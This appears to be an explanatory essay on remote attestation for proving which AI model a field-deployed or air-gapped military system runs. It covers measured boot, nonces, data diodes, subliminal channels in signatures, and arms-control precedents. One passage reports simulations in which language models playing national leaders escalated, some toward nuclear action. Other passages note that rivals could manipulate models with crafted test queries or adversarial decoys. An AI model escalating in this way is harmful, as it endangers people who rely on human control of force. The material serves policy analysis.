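# Proving to a foreign state which AI software an air-gapped or field-deployed military system runs

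## Why does remote attestation need a network connection?

In remote attestation, a device gives another party signed evidence of the software it runs. Its ordinary uses are commercial. For example, a bank's server can require this evidence from a machine before doing business with it, and a hospital's system can require it before sending health records.

Two rival states could also use the procedure. Suppose each has promised that its targeting computers run only a particular AI model, one that both sides have examined and that refers every strike to a human officer. Each would like proof that the other's machines run it. The inspected state is the one that owns the machines. The verifying state is the rival that judges the proof, or a body acting for it. The attester is the machine whose software is in question.

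No agreement of this kind is known to exist, so any account of one has to draw on computer security research, arms control practice in other fields, and proposals.

Remote attestation usually depends on a live exchange of messages, and military systems are especially poorly suited to one. Armed forces keep their classified computers off outside networks. Drones and submarines are often silent or jammed, and many drones do not come back. Whether anything can replace the live exchange depends on what purpose it serves.

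### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function H, which takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one bit, such as in one of the billions of weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash as a given file, and blind guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. Two parties can therefore compare their 256-bit hashes and be confident that they hold the same file, even if it is several hundred gigabytes long.

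A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one that passes. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the message, but not whether the message is true.

A measurement is a hash of the software, model weights or settings on a device at one moment. Evidence is a measurement signed with the device's protected key, together with something that shows its date.

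Software cannot be trusted to hash itself, because a dishonest program could report the hash of an honest one. Engineers address this with measured boot, in which each piece of software hashes the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard account, published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It gives an example with three layers. Start-up code in read-only memory hashes and then runs the bootloader, the small program that chooses and loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes and then runs the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can go on to hash an application. On an AI system, the chain would have to continue to the weights and settings. No layer may alter what the previous layer recorded about it, so the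 earlier layer either signs its record or stores it where later software cannot overwrite it.

Many computers keep that record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's boot registers. It can only extend them:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

Here m is the new measurement and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so a program that loads late cannot erase the record of one that loaded earlier. But a TPM relies on another component to supply the measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out.

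The chain starts with the root of trust, which consists of the read-only start-up code and the hardware that holds the signing key. The manufacturer usually vouches for these parts, but nothing measures them, so everyone who relies on the evidence must trust them.

### One challenge and one response

For a computer that recommends targets, the verifying state holds a reference value, the hash that the approved software should produce. A check then runs as follows.

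1. The attester starts up, and measured boot fills its registers.
2. The verifying state picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it with a request for evidence.
3. The attester gathers the measurements that the request covers.
4. The protected key signs the nonce and the measurements together.
5. The attester sends back the result, often with a log of what loaded and in which order.
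6. The verifying state checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference value.

The check depends on the nonce. Without it, the inspected state could run the approved software once, save the signed reply, install different software and keep submitting the old reply. The hash and the signature would both still pass. Since nobody could have guessed the nonce, a reply that contains it must have been produced after the verifying state chose it.

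The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. A device may take its measurements at start-up, store them securely, and sign them much later, when it gets a network connection and receives a nonce. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this and leave it to the signer to make sure that the old values still hold. Relying on the signer is reasonable between friendly parties, but much less so when the signer belongs to the state under suspicion.

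### Freshness comes from outside

Freshness is the assurance that evidence describes the device at the time claimed and is not an old copy. This assurance is never perfect, because software can change a second after the evidence is signed, so the verifying side has to decide how old is too old. The nonce is one of three common ways to establish freshness given in RFC 9334. It does not rely on the device's clock, but it requires a message into the device for every check.

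A second way to show that a report is recent is to use a synchronised clock. The device adds a signed timestamp, so the verifying state does not have to send it a challenge first. That state must then trust the clock, and in many of today's protected processors the only clock sits outside the protected area, where the owner could set it back. The two methods can also be combined. A single exchange with a nonce establishes the offset between the two sides' clocks, and the device can use timestamps from then on, as long as nobody can tamper with its clock.

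The third way uses epoch identifiers. A distributor regularly sends a new value to devices and verifiers. Evidence that contains a value must have been produced after that value was sent out, provided nobody could predict it. One broadcast serves any number of devices, which would suit a fleet. But because delivery can be late, the verifier has to accept several recent identifiers, and their number is roughly the longest delivery delay divided by the time between identifiers. If a daily identifier could take thirty days to reach a submarine, the verifying state would have to accept about thirty identifiers, and therefore evidence up to about a month old.

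A companion document, *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2025), describes three models for how the messages travel. In challenge and response, the verifier sends a request and the attester responds, as in the six steps above. In the one-way model ("uni-directional" in the original), the attester sends evidence without a request. In streaming, the verifier subscribes once and the attester keeps sending updates, sometimes through an intermediary.

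That November 2025 text was an IETF draft and has not become an RFC. Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026) published revision 20 under the same title on 28 October 2026. The draft is now in its working group's last call for comments, and its intended status has risen from informational document to proposed standard.

The one-way model doesn't quite suit a machine that cannot receive queries, because the machine must still receive data from outside. In all three models, evidence must contain a "handle" from an external source, a general term for nonces, epoch identifiers and similar values. In the one-way model, a trusted third party first sends the handle to the attester. The model is called one-way because each channel carries data in only one direction, with one channel into the attester and another out. A strictly outward channel cannot deliver the handle.

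The attester needs a value from outside that it could not have known earlier, and the verifying state needs the signed reply while that value is still recent. The mathematics does not require a network connection. In the draft, Birkholz and colleagues note that "remote" need not refer to distance on a network, only to separate systems that exchange evidence. An inspector could bring the nonce on a slip of paper. The 2026 revision also allows a nonce to be delivered to the device before a reboot and included in evidence collected afterwards, which would show that the measurement is recent as well as the signature. A network makes the check faster and cheaper, so the verifying state can repeat it whenever it likes and without warning.

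### What a matching hash proves

If attestation works and the measurement matches the reference value, the verifying state knows that a device with a particular key loaded particular bits. This rules out a secret swap of the approved model for a retrained one on that device at that start-up, but little else.

A matching hash does not establish how the software will behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated to some degree, in some runs suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Each model's hash would have matched in every run, whether or not the model escalated. These were older models, but the paper reports similar results from a 2025 study of twelve newer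 ones.

The measurement also leaves out inputs. The same model with a different standing instruction or target database is in effect a different weapon, but its hash is unchanged. The two states could and should include instructions and settings in the hash, but nobody can supply a reference value for what a camera will see. The measurement also misses changes in memory after start-up. The interaction-models draft uses start-up evidence as its example throughout and leaves the details of evidence about running software to later work.

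Attestation can also miss a second computer. RFC 9334 covers devices with several parts, such as a large router in which each slot produces evidence and a main slot collects it and reports for the whole. A drone or a command post could work the same way. But the scheme covers only the parts that report. If the attested machine runs the approved model only to pass the check while a second machine gives the orders, the evidence will be valid but won't identify the software in control.

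### Classified networks

In a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the US War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI (the most advanced general models) on its classified networks. The stated purposes include combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting operational decisions. Any rival interested in military AI would want to know about these systems.

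The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks are for secret data, and "Level 7" is a semi-official term, according to the trade news outlet Breaking Defense (2026). It also reported that some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts.

The department did not describe how these networks are wired, and the release does not use the term "air gap", which means that a system has no connection to outside networks. Militaries generally keep secret networks separate from the public internet and send any data that must cross through guarded transfer points. The difference between a true air gap and a guarded crossing hardly matters to a foreign verifying state, because in either case it cannot send in a nonce at will and get a signed reply back.

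*Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of US military AI deployments from Fudan University in China, describes how outside researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress struggle to obtain full technical details. The paper is concerned with domestic accountability, but proving to a foreign state what a system runs can only be harder.

According to the same analysis, generative AI enters military systems through interfaces, plug-ins and agents, often without being labelled a weapon, and is continuously updated. Each update to a model changes its hash, so the verifying state would need a new reference value every time. The War Department also wants to avoid dependence on any single supplier, which suggests that it will add and drop models over time. There would also be many agents to check. Within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's general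 AI platform, and had set up hundreds of thousands of agents. Many such agents can share one model and differ only in their instructions and tools, so the model's hash would reveal almost nothing about what any one of them does.

### Drones, vehicles and submarines

Systems in the field have radios but cannot count on them. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews that include people with experience in Ukraine. He describes electronic warfare that jams GPS signals and cuts the link between drone and pilot. In response, a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable connects the drone to its own side, not to the foreign state that wants to verify its software.

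Autonomy is the other response to jamming, and it makes attestation harder. Ukrainian start-ups have fielded terminal guidance, which takes over if the link fails and keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already selected. A live challenge could reach such a drone while a human is flying it, but not once the link has failed and the onboard software is in control, which is the part of the flight a verifying state cares about. This autonomy is still limited. Steckler stresses that the great majority of drones in the war are far from autonomous and that all need at least one human pilot.

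Other systems, such as ground vehicles near a front and warships at sea, can transmit but keep radio silence because a transmission would reveal their position. Submarines are the extreme case because seawater blocks ordinary radio. A submerged boat can receive little beyond slow, very-low-frequency broadcasts from shore, and it generally has to bring an antenna or a buoy to the surface to reply. A navy could send the boat an epoch identifier in such a broadcast, but the reply might have to wait until the boat returns home, weeks or months later.

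Small drones also have tight limits on power, weight and cost. According to Steckler, object-detection models that run on board perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and one Ukrainian firm supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. Basic signing chips are cheap and already built into modern phones, but one tamper-resistant enough for a hostile state to accept would cost more and compete with the battery for space. Drones on both sides carry Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia obtains through grey-market channels, so even the manufacturer would struggle to tell a verifying state which army holds which chip.

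Most of these devices also do not last long. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Attack drones that arrive destroy themselves, and many of those that don't arrive crash or are shot down, so little remains in either case to respond to a challenge.

In ordinary attestation, a device that has produced no good evidence gets no trust, and the other party can refuse it access or take it out of service. That rule is workable for a bank, but a state verifying a rival's drones has no access to refuse. If it treated missing evidence as a violation, it would have to accuse its rival after every jammed or lost aircraft. If it excused missing evidence, a rival that was cheating could withhold evidence and blame jamming or loss.

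### The owner as the suspect

These would be engineering problems, perhaps solvable ones, if both sides wanted the same thing, as they mostly do in ordinary attestation. A company that checks its own laptops for malware wants accurate results, so it buys genuine hardware and guards the keys. Between rival states, the owner is the party under suspicion. It controls the device, the building, the wires and the clock, and if it is cheating, it wants false evidence to pass.

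Commercial practice offers a partial precedent for securing a device against its owner. Birkholz and colleagues describe a case in which a manufacturer uses attestation to stop attackers, possibly including its own customers, from seeing the AI model inside its products. They also note that the owner of a device, such as a mobile phone user, often must not be able to extract its keys. But a phone user lacks the chip laboratories and intelligence services that a state could use to attack the hardware.

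The phone also comes from a third party whose assurances both sides can accept, which may not be true of a military system. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the factory must ensure that only valid keys go into devices, since an attacker who gets their own key endorsed can forge evidence at will. If the inspected state's own industry makes the processor and installs the key, the inspected side is also vouching for the root of trust.

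### How far arms control is from this

Governments have so far discussed principles. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without binding rules, and participants will keep working towards a possible accord until 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to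 more talks*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a way to check software.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting verification devices into AI data centres, possibly including those that serve military development projects, but this has not gone beyond a proposal. International verification could matter even more in these military data centres than in commercial ones.

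Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, think that arms control is unprepared for military AI. They write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They contrast AI mainly with nuclear weapons, where verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors used the pattern of neutrons each missile gave off to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which was not banned but looked the same from outside. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement, and that attempts to read a model's intentions from its internal workings are not yet mature enough to convince experts in general.

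Fujimoto and Benz concede that the political obstacles may be at least as serious as the technical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and software is harder to verify than a laboratory. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Critics of arms control add that inspections may reveal military weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Fujimoto and Benz still want states to negotiate which components, such as weights, code, training data and logs, each would open to inspection.

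Their pessimism about behaviour seems right, but the nuclear comparison proves less than they suggest. Nuclear verification identified and counted objects. The neutron detector established which missile was in front of the inspectors, but not what Moscow would do with it. A hash also identifies an object, and more precisely than any radiation detector can. The more telling difference is how long the identification remains useful. Identifying a missile one day tells an inspector something about the next, because missiles take months to build and are hard to move unseen. An operator can replace a model in minutes, so a matching hash starts to lose its value as evidence almost as soon as the device has signed it. The usual remedy is to send another nonce, which requires a communication channel that these systems lack.

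## What could a rival learn or do through an attestation channel?

The verifying state wants to send a nonce to the system and receive a signed reply. To the state that owns the system, this looks like a regular connection between a hostile intelligence service and one of its command posts.

An attestation channel exposes the system's owner to four risks. A reply may contain more than it should. The timing, number and origin of replies can reveal where forces are and how ready they are, regardless of what the replies contain. An incoming message may carry an attack. And a rival that knows exactly which software a system runs can look for flaws in its own copy of that software. Engineers can nearly eliminate some of these risks but can do little about others.

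### Content that leaks out

Suppose an air-defence command post sends its rival a signed measurement with the usual start-up log, which lists every program that loaded. If one of those programs operates a radar that the state has never admitted to owning, the rival learns that the radar exists. The report discloses too much even though the cryptography works.

Sending hashes without the log reveals less, but a hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the file's contents. Suppose a rival knows a targeting system's settings file except for two entries, a whole-number confidence threshold from 0 to 100 and one of 500 target categories. There are then only 101 × 500 = 50,500 possible files, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and to reveal the number only if a check requires it.

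*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checking AI data centres, proposes signed hashes for a similar purpose. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the inspected side keeps the readable records. The verifier can later demand that a random sample of the records go into a secure environment, which releases only an answer in a pre-agreed format.

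### Simmons and the subliminal channel

A careful owner can also read every outgoing message before releasing it. In the late 1970s American experts thought that this was enough.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes the plan. Giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was present, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

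According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the contractor TRW had developed the scheme with the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the experts had approved it, before it reached Sandia, the weapons laboratory helping with the hardware. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, saw that the Soviet Union could design its part so that each reply carried a second, hidden message. He later called this a subliminal channel. The NSA agreed that the trick worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States dropped the plan anyway because of its cost.

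The historical evidence here is limited. ScienceBlogs reports a reader's suspicion that the missile was the later MX. The cryptographic point doesn't depend on which missile it was.

Very little hidden information would have ruined the scheme. Ten bits can identify one silo in 1,000, since 2^10 is 1,024. Even fewer bits would have narrowed the search, because each one halves the number of candidates. Two bits would cut 1,000 silos to 250, and five would cut them to about 31. A device that could hide only one bit per reply could identify the silo in ten replies, provided that nobody moved the missile in the meantime. Once the Soviet Union knew which silos were full, it would have had 100 targets instead of 1,000.

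The same arithmetic applies to a drone launcher or a mobile command post. An area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres contains 100 million squares of 100 by 100 metres, so identifying the square that holds the launcher or post takes 27 bits.

### How a valid signature can carry a second message

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a one-bit example. The sender claims to have one secret encryption key but has two. The two keys turn the agreed message into different ciphertexts, both of which decrypt to that message under the same public key. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. An official who decrypts the ciphertext finds only the agreed message, but the sender's accomplice can read the bit by checking which of the two ciphertexts arrived.

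Digital signatures have room for far more. In the scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s, everyone knows a prime number p and a base ω, and the signer has a secret key u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r and calculates two values, x and y:

x = ω^r (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1), solved for y

The signature is the pair (x, y). The scheme works for any suitable r, and nobody outside can tell how the signer chose it. So the signer can use a secret message as r. An accomplice who knows u then recovers it:

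r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1)

In a small example, p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 6, the open message is 13 and the hidden one is 7. The signature is x = 17, y = 3, and it passes the public check. The accomplice recovers the hidden message by calculating (13 − 6 × 17) / 3 = 7 (mod 22).

Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. By 1998, Simmons estimated that a single signature in the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits, enough for seven of those 100-metre positions.

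An accomplice who doesn't know the secret key can still receive a few bits. Anderson describes how a signer can keep trying new random numbers until an agreed part of the signature matches the hidden message. Ten bits take about 1,024 tries on average, which is trivial for a modern chip.

### Closing the hidden channel

Anderson recommends the direct remedy, a signature scheme with no free random part. With RSA in a fixed format, a given key and message have only one valid signature, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. Some newer schemes calculate r from the message by a fixed rule. This is a weaker remedy here, because someone who checks the signature without the secret key cannot tell whether the device followed the rule.

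The owner should read each message before it leaves. If the system uses separate keys for encryption and decryption, the "host" (Simmons's term for the state on whose territory the equipment sits) can hold the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it. If one key does both jobs, the host cannot have it in advance, because it could then forge messages. It has to forward each message first and check it afterwards, which may be too late to stop a leak.

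Even a device that can produce only one valid signature for each message can leak information through the timing of its replies. If it can delay a reply by any whole number of milliseconds from 0 to 1,023, the delay can carry ten bits. The owner can prevent this by holding replies and releasing them at fixed times. Deliberate failures are harder to deal with, because a device that breaks down on Tuesdays and Fridays may be sending a message or may simply be unreliable.

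All this matters most if the rival built the signing device, as in the silo plan. Anderson describes two precautions from work on seismic sensors for a nuclear test ban. Designers wanted the keys to be generated inside the package only after both sides had sealed it, so that neither side would know them. That would defeat the ElGamal trick above, but not the trial-and-error version. They also proposed that one side make several devices and let the other take a sample apart. If a state dismantles nine out of ten devices, chosen at random, a single rigged device has a one in ten chance of escaping inspection.

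If the owner builds its own device, most of the worry about hidden messages goes away, apart from the risk of a spy on its staff, but the rival has less reason to believe the evidence.

### When, where and how many

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not the fact that someone sent it. Suppose a brigade has 60 mobile launchers that each report at six every morning, and one day 22 are silent. The rival can infer that about a third of the brigade is moving, broken or getting ready for something, possibly before any satellite passes overhead. A submarine at sea would risk even more by reporting.

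A rival could also estimate the size of the fleet from a few device serial numbers if they run in sequence. If the rival has seen k different numbers and the highest is m, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. Ten reports with different serial numbers, the highest being 440, would suggest a fleet of about 483. Allied statisticians used this kind of reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production.

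Random identifiers would prevent that calculation. The owner could also collect all reports at one national office and release them in a monthly batch, which would hide where and when each one originated. But the number of reports is hard to hide, because the rival can't confirm that no launcher is missing from the batch without some idea of how many launchers exist. In the silo plan, the designers had to prove the number of missiles and hide their locations, so they could at least try to separate the two. The owner of a drone fleet may have to prove the number of drones while also keeping it secret.

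Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay about monitoring the training of advanced AI, warns that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can learn more by comparing the reports with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications. It can also store them and wait for better tools, so the owner has to consider what the rival might work out years from now.

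### A way in

A nonce is about the safest thing a rival could send, because it has a fixed length and the device only has to copy and sign it. Real attestation requests usually contain other data too, such as a list of the measurements wanted, certificates and protocol options. With each addition, more of the weapon's software has to process data written by the rival.

If the software that reads attestation requests has a flaw, a rival might be able to exploit it with a malformed request, for example to freeze a coastal missile battery's fire-control computer just before an amphibious landing. If the agreement also lets the rival put test questions to an AI model in the system, the rival can write those questions to manipulate the model.

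The nonce carries some risk because the rival chooses all of its bits and they are supposed to look meaningless. If the rival had planted hostile code in the device, a particular nonce could activate it. The owner can easily prevent this by hashing the nonce together with a random number of its own and passing only the result to the device. The owner then discloses the random number with the reply, so the rival can still confirm that the reply came after the nonce, but it can no longer predict what the device will receive.

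Keeping the system off outside networks helps a great deal, but attackers have crossed air gaps before, and the damage can be physical. Anderson recounts how the American and Israeli Stuxnet virus destroyed about 1,000 of the 4,700 centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

A channel that carries nothing inward removes this cost altogether, and data diodes exist to enforce that.

### Knowing the exact version

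The last drawback exists even if the channel is perfect. To compare a measurement with a reference value, the verifying state, or someone it trusts, must know what the approved software is. In the arrangement imagined earlier, both sides have examined the model itself.

If an air-defence battery uses an image model to tell aircraft from decoys, a rival with a copy of the weights can test thousands of paint schemes and decoy shapes on the model until one works, without access to the battery itself. A rival that knows only the version numbers of the surrounding software can do less, but it can still look up the published flaws in those versions.

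The US War Department has already publicly named the eight companies that will supply AI to its classified networks. But a rival would learn much more from the exact version of a model than from its supplier's name, and more still from the model's weights.

AI that is good at finding and exploiting flaws probably makes this disclosure riskier. Besides looking up published flaws, a rival with an exact copy of the software can have AI search for new ones faster than a team of human analysts could.

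Defenders can use the same tools, but attestation limits how much this offsets the benefit to attackers. A company can fix a flaw the day it discovers it. For a state under an attestation agreement, a fix changes the software's hash, so the state must either run software that fails the check or wait for its rival to approve the repair. It also has to show the rival the repaired version, and comparing the two versions will often reveal where the flaw was. Older machines still waiting for the repair are then in more danger than before.

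The parties could allow emergency repairs to run for, say, two weeks before anyone examines them. That would protect an honest state, but it would also let a dishonest one run any software it chose for that long.

A neutral body could hold the reference values and tell the rival only whether the system matches them. This would keep the version secret if both states trusted the body and nobody had infiltrated it.

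### Why access for inspectors is also access for spies

Monitoring an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Arms control scholars have studied this problem for decades, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it explains why states so seldom agree to limit weapons. If no level of access satisfies both sides, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer one.

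They set this out in a formal model in which one state might secretly arm and the other watches. For a deal that relies only on the watching state's own intelligence, the condition is, in slightly simplified notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the punishment a cheat can expect. S is the value the deal creates, which cheating would forfeit, λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where G is the gain from being armed and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ discounts the future.

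Suppose that δ is close to 1, k is negligible, λ is 0.1 and G is four times S. Then 0.1 + 0.9τ must be at least 0.4, so the deal holds only if the rival detects cheating at least a third of the time. If its spies and satellites can't detect cheating that often, the arming state must allow monitoring. Monitoring raises τ, but it also improves the rival's chances in a war.

The model applies better to warships than to software. It assumes that others learn at once when a state has successfully armed, because that state wants to use its new strength as leverage. A state that had swapped one AI model for another might well prefer to keep the change secret.

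The history is more persuasive. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since no one could build a battleship unnoticed, but they failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and an ally that saw the shortage might have stopped believing in Britain's guarantees. The 60 launchers pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

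In the 1990s, Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq no longer had weapons to hide but obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. A state that refused to attest a particular command post could be misunderstood in the same way.

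Better technology may not solve this, because a tool that collects more information about compliance often collects more of everything else as well (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*). Vaynman proposes three questions about any new technology: how much it lets a state see without the other's cooperation, whether the states can demonstrate control over what it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier.

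Attestation does badly on two of the three. Satellites cannot read a model's weights, so if the owner refuses to cooperate, a rival has few other ways to check, and software is easy to hide. Attestation could do unusually well on the third, control over information. A 256-bit reply, in a format that both sides have agreed and the owner has checked, is much easier to control than what an inspector sees and records.

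### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks that these problems reinforce one another. A state afraid of what its rival might infer restricts the data it provides, which leaves the rival less certain about compliance. The rival can recover some certainty through better analysis, but that makes it harder for the first state to know what it is giving away, so it assumes the worst and restricts more. Meanwhile, the rival's politicians cite the uncertainty as a reason to demand more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

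His answer is a design requirement he calls filterability. It should be technically possible to separate the claim about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore other information they see is not enough. Designers would have to test for leaks under repeated questioning and in combination with other data, since replies that are harmless individually may reveal sensitive information when combined.

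There is some early evidence that this can work. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He cautions that it doesn't show that an entire monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state, and he calls the equivalent claim for AI data centres conjecture. His own example is a US–Chinese agreement on large training runs, which take place in data centres, and a weapon in the field would be harder to verify.

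The loop is plausible, but it doesn't have to continue. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. According to Coe and Vaynman, the later round of talks succeeded with narrower inspections and, at one factory, a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing the details of permitted ones. The United States signed even though its officials understood the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules.

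### Telemetry and the dispute at Votkinsk

Rival states have also opened data channels about their most sensitive weapons. A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use, called telemetry, to its engineers. A rival that records these signals can learn a good deal about the missile's range and payload.

The SALT II agreement of 1979 let each side encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. One of the American participants, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, lists this among the concessions that turned him against the agreement and calls it a "Catch 22". To complain about encryption, the United States would have had to explain what it needed from the signals, and so reveal what it could intercept.

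The START treaty of 1991 went much further, banning encryption on nearly all missile test flights and requiring each side to hand over recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. Its successor, New START, limited the exchange to an equal number of launches on each side, at most five a year, and let both countries encrypt the rest. New START's expiry this year removed the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces, according to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026).

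The superpowers' sharing of missile telemetry is evidence against the idea that no state would ever accept such a channel. Telemetry describes how well a weapon performs, which is arguably more sensitive than a hash. But the precedent covers only some of the risks. The data came from test flights that the owner had scheduled, so it revealed nothing about where missiles stood on alert, and neither superpower let the other send messages to its missiles.

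The Votkinsk dispute shows that even an agreed channel can be fragile. Under the intermediate-range missile treaty, American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, with the right to X-ray certain large containers as they left. In March 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect, the Soviet side moved several missiles out without allowing the scans, during an argument over how the inspectors would operate the X-ray equipment. The two governments then settled the procedures, and scanning went ahead. They had been arguing over the kind of detail that would fill an attestation agreement, such as who controls the equipment and what it records.

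### Is any channel worth the cost?

Some analysts oppose AI arms control altogether, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. But someone who supports arms control in general could still think that the risks of an attestation channel outweigh its benefits.

One argument against attestation is that the verifying state gets very little, only proof that one device loaded certain bits at one start-up. In return, the owner permanently gives up information that its rival will find most useful in a war, when the agreement may no longer exist. The exchange also favours cheats, because a dishonest state can attest a machine it keeps for that purpose and expose nothing that matters, while an honest state exposes the machines it will fight with. States could instead agree on rules about features that are visible from outside. *Arms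 Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) suggests rules on the size, weight or payload of AI-enabled weapons, which would not require a connection to any system.

This argument seems right when applied to a live, two-way channel to a deployed weapon. A submarine could reveal its location by sending a hash, and keeping that location secret matters more than anything the hash could prove.

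A rival could learn or do much less through a limited channel. Suppose the owner sends one batch of hashes a month from equipment in a depot, signs them with a scheme that uses no randomness, inspects them before sending, and accepts no data in return. The rival then learns no battlefield locations and cannot use the channel to get into the equipment. Rules about payload cannot replace attestation, because two drones of the same weight can run entirely different models. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets.

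That is too optimistic for weapons. The monthly batch would still give the rival a rough count of the equipment, and someone outside the owner's control would still have to know which software is approved. The channel also doesn't stop a state from attesting a machine it never intends to use. A state could reasonably accept these weaknesses for a logistics model or a system that refers strikes to a human officer, because a rival gains little from studying that software, but it would be foolish to accept them for the model its air defences use to decide which aircraft to ignore.

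## Can evidence leave by a one-way channel?

A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. If a command post sent its evidence out through one, the owner would not have to fear an attack through that channel, but the verifying state would have no way to deliver a nonce.

### How a data diode works

Most diodes use optical fibre. Each end of an ordinary fibre link has a light source for sending and a light sensor for receiving. A diode connects the sender's source to the receiver's sensor and leaves no path for light to travel back. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70. They used a fibre splitter to join two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light, and put tape over the receiver's transmit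 port. The splitter feeds some of the sender's light back to the sender, whose equipment won't transmit without an incoming signal.

A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can change its rules. A one-way optical link has no light path for incoming traffic, and an attacker can't create one by sending a message.

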